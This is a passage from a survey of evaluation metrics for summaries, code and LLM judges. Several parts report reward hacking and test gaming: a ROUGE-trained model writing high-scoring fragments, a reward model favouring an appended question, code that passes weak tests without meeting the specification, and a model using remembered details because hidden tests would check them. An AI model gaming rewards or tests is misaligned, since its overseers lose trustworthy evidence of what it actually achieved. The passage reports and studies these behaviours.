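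The 2022 paper also asked how well ROUGE compares systems that are close together. In a survey of recent papers, the average improvement that researchers reported on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, on a scale from 0 to 100. The team recalculated τ using only pairs of systems at most 0.5 points apart:

| Dataset | τ over all pairs | τ over pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
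| Bhandari and colleagues' data | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Most of ROUGE's system-level agreement came from pairs of systems separated by wide margins. On the small differences that researchers typically published, its agreement was close to chance. The figures in the second column are uncertain, since only about 24 pairs in SummEval were that close, and the human grades may not have been precise enough to order them correctly. Deutsch and colleagues still expected steady gains in ROUGE over several years to reflect real progress, even if many individual gains did not.

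### Training on ROUGE

Unlike the studies above, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) tested what happens when a model learns to raise its ROUGE score. For each training article in CNN/DailyMail, the model wrote one summary by random sampling and another by always choosing the most probable next word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L score of the two and less likely if it had the lower.

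They trained one model in the ordinary way, to predict the next word of the reference, and a second on the ROUGE reward alone. A third used a mixed objective:

Mixed loss = γ × ROUGE loss + (1 − γ) × next-word loss

They set γ to 0.9984, which compensates for the different sizes of the two losses. They included the next-word loss to keep the text readable, because it rewards the model for writing probable sentences.

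For 100 test articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance (how well it captured the article's important parts). The workers did not know which model had written each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
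| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst summaries. Readability fell by more than two and a half points. Relevance also fell, even though it is closer than readability to what ROUGE is supposed to measure.

For example, one summary of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix opened with two good sentences copied from the article, then broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the model trained to predict the next word. The fragments contained names and words likely to appear in the reference, and ROUGE does not check whether they form sentences. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

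The training also made ROUGE worse at ranking the systems. ROUGE-1 correctly placed the mixed model above the one trained on next words, but it put the worst of the three models first. Nobody could have predicted this from agreement measured on earlier systems, because none of them had learned to write such fragments.

The mixed model suggests that ROUGE was still useful as part of a reward. People rated its summaries highest, though they beat those from ordinary training by only about 0.3 points on each scale. A developer choosing by ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L alone would instead have picked the model whose summaries people rated lowest.

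### Selecting with ROUGE and with a reward model

Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI compared ROUGE with a reward model trained on human choices. Their main task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. For the training data, labellers chose the better of two summaries in about 65,000 comparisons.

The team tested each score with best-of-n selection, using it to pick one summary from up to 2,048 per post, all generated by a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Labellers compared the selected summaries with human-written references. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked sooner than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. It also seemed to decline much faster after the peak. Training heavily to maximize the score from an early reward model eventually made summaries worse too.

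The team also measured how often each score agreed with a labeller about which summary in a single pair was better. Both summaries came from the same model, so this is very close to the comparison that best-of-n selection requires. "Length" means always preferring the longer summary.

| Source of both summaries | Another labeller | Reward model (6.7B) | ROUGE | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model trained on references, Reddit | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
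| 6.7B model trained on references, Reddit | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B model trained on human feedback, Reddit | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| 6.7B model trained on references, news | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

The reward model agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did, even on news articles, which were not in its training data. ROUGE agreed with labellers only slightly more often than a rule of choosing the longer summary, and on news articles it agreed less often. For pairs of summaries from the model trained on human feedback, ROUGE did no better than chance.

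If scores and judgements are jointly normal, ROUGE's 57.7% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.24 with one labeller's judgements, and the reward model's 70.8% to a correlation of 0.61. As a rough forecast, selecting summaries by ROUGE should then achieve about a quarter of the improvement that the labeller's own choices would, and selecting by the reward model about three fifths. Under this forecast, quality would rise with every extra candidate, but it peaked early when summaries were selected by ROUGE. This shows that ROUGE's errors among the highest-scoring summaries were worse than its average agreement suggested.

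ROUGE could also miss improvements between systems. Labellers clearly preferred summaries of Reddit posts from models trained on human feedback to those from models trained on references, but the preferred summaries scored slightly lower on ROUGE. Gehrmann points out that Stiennon and colleagues did not test the meaning-based metrics available at the time. A learned reward beat word overlap, but a metric such as BERTScore might have come closer to the learned reward.

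The 6.7B reward model could handle mistakes like the one in the bank example. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time. It was less reliable when people improved a summary by shortening it, scoring the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred that version 76.4% of the time.

The researchers tested a smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters. They took reference summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end. The model scored the version with the irrelevant question higher about two thirds of the time. Many other Reddit posts in the data do ask for advice, so the question may have been a useful clue to quality in summaries of those posts. A developer who used this model to select summaries would have favoured ones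 that ended with the question.

### Rewards after ROUGE

One early response to ROUGE's weaknesses was to add a reward for factual consistency. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) rewarded entailment, meaning that one text follows logically from another. A summary that reverses who sued whom should fail such a test even if all its words match. The entailment reward worked better combined with ROUGE than alone. The final system paired it with a version of ROUGE that gives more weight to important words, and human judges rated the system's summaries more relevant and readable than those of an earlier model trained without these rewards.

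A consistency reward is not enough on its own, because a summary can be accurate and nearly useless. In one of Stiennon and colleagues' examples, a labeller rated a post's title as a summary of the post, and gave it 7 out of 7 for accuracy but only 3 for coverage and 2 overall. A model rewarded for consistency alone could learn to write summaries that contain very little information.

Developers later turned to reward models trained on human preferences, as Stiennon and colleagues had done, and to LLM judges. Some judges apply a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria that they score separately instead of giving one general preference. Gehrmann's survey of this work suggests that using several signals can reduce the problems of optimising a single score.

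The newer scorers still make many mistakes on single summaries. In 2025 Gehrmann tested LLM judges on SEAHORSE, a dataset of more than 100,000 human judgements of summaries in several languages. The judges received the same instructions as the human annotators and decided whether each article supported what its summary said. On 7,793 summaries, their answers matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time. Their correlations with those labels were between 0.42 and 0.50, while a smaller model trained on SEAHORSE judgements reached 0.59.

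The trained model's advantage may partly come from having learned to copy the annotators' habits. Two people judging the same summary agreed only 73% of the time, so no scorer could have matched the labels much more closely without learning those habits. Other evidence is mixed. Gehrmann cites one 2025 study in which LLM judges beat dedicated metrics in a similar test, and another in which their scores correlated poorly with human ratings of summaries. The SEAHORSE results also pool summaries of many articles, so they don't measure how well a scorer agrees with people when comparing summaries of the same article.

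A second LLM judge may be a less useful check than a developer would hope. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer on 89% of the SEAHORSE summaries, far more often than either matched the human label. They evidently made many of the same mistakes, so metric interference that affects one could easily affect the other.

A judge's accuracy on existing summaries may also overstate how well it will guide training. The SEAHORSE summaries came from models that had never trained against these judges. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, the larger reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the 6.7B model trained on references, but on only 62.3% of pairs from the model trained on human feedback. Agreement between labellers fell even more, so the second set of pairs was harder for people too. As training improves a model's summaries, the remaining differences become harder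 to judge, and the reward becomes less reliable even if the model has not learned to exploit it.

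## Scoring code by similarity and by tests

People often disagree about whether a summary is good. A program is easier to judge reliably, because a developer can run it and check the results. But writing those checks takes work, and for years researchers mostly scored generated code the way they scored translations, by comparing it with a reference solution.

### Similarity to a reference solution

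BLEU treats code like any other text. CodeBLEU, a 2020 adaptation for code, is a weighted average of four scores. Two count matching token sequences, one of them giving extra weight to the language's keywords. The other two compare the programs' grammatical structure and how data passes between their variables.

A few tokens can decide whether a program works, so a wrong program may still score well on similarity. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) gives the example of a task to join the strings "a", "b" and "c". One model answered with `set(['a','b','b'])`, which joins nothing and leaves out "c", yet it scored 48 out of 100 on BLEU. The task comes from CoNaLa, a dataset of short Python problems on which the best models scored about 33 overall.

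In the study, 16 programmers rated five models' answers to 472 CoNaLa tasks. BLEU scored OpenAI's Codex (33.0) and the best version of the TranX model (33.1) almost the same, but the programmers rated Codex 60 out of 100 and TranX 40. CodeBLEU scored Codex clearly highest, but its scores did not differ significantly between three versions of TranX that the programmers rated 27, 35 and 40.

Five models make only ten pairs, so the researchers created more by swapping between 1% and 30% of a model's answers for better or worse ones from the other models. For each pair, they checked whether the metric and the human ratings led to the same conclusion: that one model was significantly better, or that there was no significant difference. These are the shares of pairs in which the conclusions differed:

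| Difference between the models on the metric | BLEU | CodeBLEU | ROUGE-L | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | 85.5% | 80.9% | 72.0% | 64.7% |
| Significant, 2 to 5 points | 15.1% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 16.2% |
| Significant, 5 to 10 points | 12.0% | 5.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Significant, over 10 points | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On CoNaLa, a lead of less than five points on any metric did not reliably show that people would prefer the leading model. For BLEU, the lead had to be about ten points. On a second dataset, of Python classes describing cards in the game Hearthstone, a two-point lead was enough for chrF and ROUGE-L, but BLEU's ranking differed from people's on about a quarter of the model pairs more than two points apart. All the Hearthstone pairs derived from two original models, so the two-point threshold may not hold elsewhere.

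The method came from a 2021 study of code summarisation, in which Roy and colleagues had people rate five models' descriptions of 383 pieces of Java code. No metric was reliable when two models' scores were less than two points apart, and BLEU was the most likely to show a difference that people did not see. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) reused these ratings to test metrics, including some that compare a description with the code itself. Such metrics do not need a human-written description, so a developer could use them to choose among descriptions of new code.

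These thresholds apply to averages and are of little use for comparing two single programs. Evtikhiev and Sokolov did not analyse single answers, because earlier work had suggested that about 15 ratings per answer are necessary and they had between four and five. In their results, the 95% interval for Codex's average chrF score was about ±2.6 points over 472 answers, which implies a standard deviation of about 29 points among its individual scores. Part of that spread comes from differences between tasks, but a five-point gap between two programs is still small by comparison.

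### Tests as a measure of correctness

Tests compare what a program does with what it should do, so they do not penalise an unusual but correct solution for its wording. HumanEval, a widely used benchmark, has 164 Python problems, each with a hidden set of tests. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the standard measure, pass@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts passes:

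pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of programs the model wrote for a problem, c is the number that passed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten programs passed, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53.

Passing tests is only a proxy for correctness, because a few tests cannot cover every input. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests automatically. A language model suggests inputs, and a program produces many variations of them, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus compares the tested code's results with those of a reference solution. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 764 additional tests per problem and caught a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests.

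*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes what such programs get wrong. In one problem, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. Another solution failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow on large inputs.

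They also found that a weaker model's passing programs were more likely to be wrong, consistently across several model families. The original tests therefore inflated weak models' pass rates proportionally more than strong models'. This makes the models look closer than they are but need not change their order, so comparing rankings could easily miss the problem.

### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench applies the same idea to real software. Each task gives the model a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model must write a *patch*, a set of changes to the project's code, to fix the problem. The tests come from the patch that the project's developers used to fix it. They check that the model's patch works and that other functions still work.

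In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for two versions of the benchmark, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks that software developers had checked). When a model's patch and the developers' patch behaved differently on a new test, two of the researchers reviewed the case. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values in either of two inputs. The original test only covered missing values in both, so a patch that crashed when only one input had missing values still passed.

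The team found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. On those tasks, 28.4% of passing patches in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong. The team also fixed the program that reads the test results, which had recorded some failures as passes. Together, the two corrections found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted. There may be more, since GPT-4o's additional tests could miss faults too.

Correcting these errors hardly changed the ranking of systems. On Verified, the leader fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and the runner-up fell from 54.2% to the same score. On Lite, 18 of the 44 places on the leaderboard changed, but no system moved more than three places, and the top six stayed in order. The old leaderboard was therefore adequate for choosing a coding system, but someone deciding whether to install a passing patch for one of the poorly tested Lite tasks would have faced a more than one in four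 chance that it was wrong.

A patch can also work correctly and still be unacceptable to the software's maintainers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this directly in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between 2024 and 2025, along with 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

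The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human patches, so their decisions were strict or inconsistent. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this correction, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some objections were about style and project conventions, but others were that the patch broke other code or did not fix the problem.

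The tests also missed a difference in code quality between models. Of the study's 95 tasks, GPT-5 passed 61, Claude Opus 4 passed 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 63, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially weaker than the Claude models'.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. The study covers older models, and newer ones may do better.

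Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark based on whether maintainers would accept a patch (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the criteria. Tests check the patch's behaviour, automatic rules limit which files it may change, and an LLM judge assesses qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

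In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so the code would pass an ordinary test, but it failed the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October. The new version has 43% more essential criteria, including some for *thoroughness*, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Scores fell by very different amounts:

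| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth place, though the top two models stayed the same. The tasks also became larger and more varied, so the stricter criteria explain only part of the change. But a benchmark's ranking evidently depends on the criteria its developers set for patches.

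### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the problem report, so a correct patch that used any other name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three faults.

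OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the 500 in Verified. METR found far fewer wrong rejections when maintainers reviewed a small sample of failed patches. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 tasks. The two results are compatible, since most failed patches may really be wrong even if the tasks that a strong model repeatedly fails are often faulty.

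OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others were so incomplete that partial fixes could pass. Human reviewers named incomplete tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents.

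The best model had still passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% were broken and it failed only 19.7%, the broken tasks it passed made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Incomplete tests could explain some of those passes. Where the tests required something the description omitted, the model must have guessed the requirement or gotten it from another source.

### Repeated sampling with imperfect tests

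Developers often use tests for selection by having a model write programs until one passes. Suppose the attempts at a task are independent. Each has a probability p of being correct and passing, and a probability f of being wrong but passing. The developer accepts the first program that passes, which is correct with probability

p + (1 − p − f)p + (1 − p − f)²p + … = p / (p + f)

Each term is the chance that all earlier attempts failed the tests and the next one is correct. If the developer stops after a fixed number of attempts, the chances of accepting a correct program and a wrong one shrink by the same factor. The share of accepted programs that are correct therefore stays at p/(p + f), however many attempts the developer allows.

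| p | f | Maximum attempts | Accepts a correct program | Accepts a wrong program | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 20 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 | 91% | 9% | 0% |

With p and f both at 0.05, half of the accepted programs are wrong. Choosing an accepted program from a hundred attempts by this model therefore yields a correct one no more often than a single attempt by the model with p at 0.5. The same tests rank the two models correctly, with pass rates of 10% and 55%, but they would also give both a pass@100 of almost 100%.

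The gain from selecting with a graded score grows slowly with more drafts, but accuracy here has a fixed ceiling because the tests give every passing program the same top score. The developer can raise the ceiling only by improving the model or the tests. Cutting f from 0.05 to 0.005 would raise the weaker model's accuracy from 50% to 91%, the same gain as a tenfold increase in p.

Wrong rejections lower the ceiling too. If the tests reject a share r of correct programs, accuracy becomes

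(1 − r)p / [(1 − r)p + f]

where p is now the probability that an attempt is correct, whether or not it passes. With p and f at 0.05 and half of the correct programs rejected, accuracy falls from 50% to 33%. Stroebl and colleagues consider wrong rejections a smaller problem, since a developer can simply generate more programs until a correct one passes. That holds if the tests never pass a wrong program. Otherwise, each extra attempt is another chance to accept one.

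The accuracy is constant for a single task, or for tasks of equal difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.005, and f = 0.05 for both. After one attempt per task, 83% of accepted programs are correct, because most of them solve easy tasks. After many attempts, the developer has accepted a program for every task, and only 50% are correct. Accuracy falls because the later attempts mainly add programs for hard tasks, where 91% of the passing programs are wrong.

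Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect in real models. They generated 200 programs per problem on HumanEval, selected one with the original tests, and judged it with the extended tests. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. Most problems were either easy or very hard for a given model, and false passes were more common on the hard ones. For some weaker models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

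They then weighed the harm of a wrong program against the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is c times the benefit, another attempt at a task is worthwhile only when p is greater than c × f. With c at 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they tested, even if computing had been free. At higher values of c, some models were not worth using at all. The limit depends on the model and the tests, and the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly for the Code Llama models than for Llama 3.1 70B.

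The same arithmetic applies to training data. Developers often generate many solutions, discard those that fail tests, and train a model on the rest. With p and f both at 0.05, half the retained examples would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues also found that wrong programs that passed the tests tended to be less readable than correct ones and followed naming instructions less often, so a model could also learn poor style from them.

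### Satisfying the tests instead of the specification

So far, f has been a fixed property of a model and a test suite, but it may rise if the model can see the tests or trains on their results. Suppose the only visible test for a sorting function checks that it turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. Both a function that sorts and one that always returns [1, 2, 3] would pass. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with imperfect tests may learn to exploit gaps in the tests instead of solving the tasks, although their experiments cover only selection.

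Hidden tests with different inputs would catch the fake sorting function. HumanEval+ provides such tests when developers select programs with the original tests and reserve the additional ones for evaluation. But if they also use the additional tests for selection, those tests no longer provide an independent check. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the errors they found if they had both selected and evaluated programs with the original tests. Metric interference in translation is a similar problem, where a score used to choose an output overstates its quality.

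Hiding the tests during the task may not be enough if the model has seen the solution in training. SWE-bench hides its tests from models, but its projects are public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software and decided to add it because "hidden tests will check new behavior".

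To see how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. When a model bases its patch on such recall, a pass no longer shows that it could work out what the user wanted, even if the patch is good, and the model may do worse on private code it has never seen.

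Cognition keeps its FrontierCode tasks private for this reason, and tries to find gaps in its criteria before scoring any model. Each task's author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch. Devin looks for further tricks. The author also writes a valid patch that differs from the reference, to check that the criteria accept it. When a task asks the model to write its own tests, Cognition runs them on the original faulty code, where they must fail. Otherwise, a test that passes with or without the bug would look like evidence that the patch works.

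By Cognition's own measurement, the first version of FrontierCode wrongly accepted patches 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. In the repeated-sampling example, reducing f by 81% would raise the weaker model's accuracy from 50% to 84%. But each FrontierCode task took its author more than 40 hours. A developer selecting patches for everyday work will rarely have tests that good, and may have to rely on tests that a language model wrote, which can contain mistakes.

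## Picking the best of several answers with an LLM judge

Many tasks, such as giving advice or explaining a topic, have no tests to run, so developers often select answers with an LLM judge instead.

Interest in LLM judges grew quickly after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed closely with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. The evidence since then is much stronger for using these judges to rank models than to choose individual answers.

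### Judges that rank models well

In *Correct Looks Better* (ICML 2026), Remeli and Hardt tested judges on questions with known answers. They used five benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and removed any multiple-choice options so that models had to write out their answers. Between 10 and 27 models answered each benchmark. A judge then saw two models' answers to the same question, but was not shown the correct answer, and chose the one it considered more likely to be right.

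The Bradley-Terry model turns such verdicts into a ranking. It gives each model i a strength θᵢ, and the chance that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts.

With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as the judge, this ranking had an average Kendall's τ of 0.80 with the ranking by accuracy. It put between 6% and 9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four benchmarks, but 20% on SimpleQA. That is a τ of 0.6, so the "τ above 0.79" in Remeli and Hardt's conference slides does not hold for every benchmark. The SimpleQA result is still surprisingly good, since gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the questions. When gpt-oss-20b marked each answer as right or wrong instead of comparing two answers, the resulting ranking put 38% of model pairs in the wrong order.

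In almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the verdict, and repetition often decided it instead. Some models fail to stop after their final answer and repeat parts of it. Remeli and Hardt added repeated text to one answer in each of 500 pairs and had OpenAI's o3 judge them. The repetition lowered an answer's chance of winning from 65% to 29%, but it made almost no difference when only one of the two answers was right.

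Less accurate models also repeated themselves more, so the judge's bias against repetition helped rank the models correctly. τ was still 0.68 when computed only on the pairs that correctness could not decide. This kind of clue is likely to be less useful for choosing among one model's drafts, because they share that model's tendencies.

### Biases towards particular systems

A judge that is more accurate on single decisions can still be worse at ranking systems. Suppose people prefer system X's answer to system Y's on 55 of 100 prompts. One judge agrees with them on 90 of the prompts, but people preferred X on all ten of the others. That judge gives X 45 wins and ranks Y first. Another judge picks the wrong winner on a random 40% of prompts. It gives X about 51 wins per hundred prompts, so with enough prompts it ranks X first.

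*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judges for such biases. Eight were reward models, and the other 40 came from prompting ten LLMs in four ways each. Each judge scored 63 systems' answers to 500 prompts, and the paper compared the judge's ranking of the systems with one from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of chatbot answers.

The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a τ of 0.83, and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. Judges that did better on RewardBench, which tests choices between two individual answers, did not always rank systems better. The prompts and the wording of the judges' instructions also differed between the two benchmarks, so biases may not be the only reason for this mismatch.

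Most of the judges shared some biases. They scored the chat model Athene-70B far too generously, often ranking it first. Humans ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges whose bias varied more from system to system tended to rank the systems less accurately (a correlation of −0.56). The judges did not consistently favour systems built on the same model as themselves.

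Many judges also exaggerated the gap between strong and weak systems. Where people preferred the stronger system's answer about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B usually did so more than 90% of the time. Exaggerating the gap does not change the order of the systems, and judges that exaggerated more tended to rank them better.

A judge's bias towards one system's style is harmless when every draft comes from that system, so a judge that ranks systems badly on *JuStRank* may still be good at selecting drafts. A developer who needs a judge to both rank systems and select drafts has to test it on both tasks.

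### A test of best-of-four selection

Landesberg tested selection directly in March 2026, on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidate answers. Two came from the same configuration of Llama 3.3 70B, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, taking into account its helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. The data already included a reference score for every answer, which stood for target quality. These are the main results when the highest-scoring answer was kept and ties were broken at random:

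| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers with the same GPT-5 score | 66.5% |
| Pairs in the right order, leaving out ties | 67.6% |
| Pairs in the right order, counting a tie as half right | 55.2% |
| Prompts on which GPT-5 chose the best answer | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

GPT-5 achieved about a fifth of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved, and it picked the best of four answers only slightly more often than the 25% expected by chance. Its pooled correlation of 0.47 might still persuade a developer that it was a reasonable selector.

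Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By Robinson's equation, agreement about which answers to the same prompt were better therefore contributed only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or 0.06, to the pooled correlation. The other 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had better answers overall. Landesberg also proves that any pooled correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%.

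Recovery can also mislead if the candidates are unrealistic. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful answers that raised the pooled correlation to 0.82, recovery rose to 67.2%. This was because most of the possible gain now came from avoiding an obviously bad answer, not because GPT-5 had become better at choosing among good ones.

Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about twenty different scores. At least two answers shared the top score on 99% of 500 sampled prompts, so the final choice was nearly always partly random. Some of these ties may have been correct. Two of the four answers to each prompt came from the same configuration, and Landesberg describes one of them as a duplicate control. These two answers form one of the six possible pairs, which is close to the 16.1% of pairs that also tied on the reference score.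 If they were often identical, many prompts had only three distinct candidates.

Results for five other judges, on 500 of the prompts, varied widely:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
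| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

Pooled correlation ranks these five judges in the same order as recovery does, so a developer who used it only to choose among them would have picked the best one, but would have expected too much from most of them. Ties do not explain all the differences in recovery, because Gemini-2.5-flash tied slightly less often than Claude Sonnet 4 but had half the recovery.

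### How far the result carries over

The single-author study took the reference scores as given, so GPT-5.2's lead is hard to interpret. Its pooled correlation with the reference scores was 0.87, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5, an earlier model from the same developer. GPT-5.2 may be a much better judge, or its preferences may simply resemble those behind the reference scores.

Recovery was poor on one other dataset and very good on another. Landesberg used 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, every answer being either right or wrong. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%. The two correlations were closer because only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, with four answers each, the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7%. LLM judges therefore do not always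 select poorly.

Landesberg gives rough targets for the within-prompt correlation needed in best-of-four selection: 0.17 for 25% recovery, 0.42 for 50%, and 0.76 for 75%. GPT-5 reached only 21.0% recovery despite a correlation of 0.27, so the targets don't replace measuring recovery.

Most developers draw all their candidates from a single model, but the main study did not, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Landesberg tested the single-model setup with only 24 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The pooled correlation was 0.70, yet recovery was only 2.2%. With so few prompts, the true recovery could be much higher or lower.

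*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) gives another reason to expect lower figures for samples from one model. Its judges' scores for advice quality had a reliability of 0.78 when used to compare different models, but 0.59 when used to compare samples from the same model.

### Comparing two answers at a time

If a judge gives two answers the same score, a developer can show the judge both answers together and ask which is better. Landesberg had GPT-5 do this for 7,000 pairs. Compared with GPT-5's separate scores for the same answers, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones with an unhelpful answer, which raised both recovery figures.

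GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its separate scores did not show. On 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same separate score, although their reference scores differed. When it compared those answers directly, it nearly always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

Choosing among four answers takes six comparisons per prompt. For 3,741 prompts, Landesberg combined whatever comparisons were available, and recovery rose from 20.7% with separate scores to 51.3%. Almost none of these prompts had all six comparisons, however. In a smaller test that did include all six, comparing answers gave worse results than scoring them separately:

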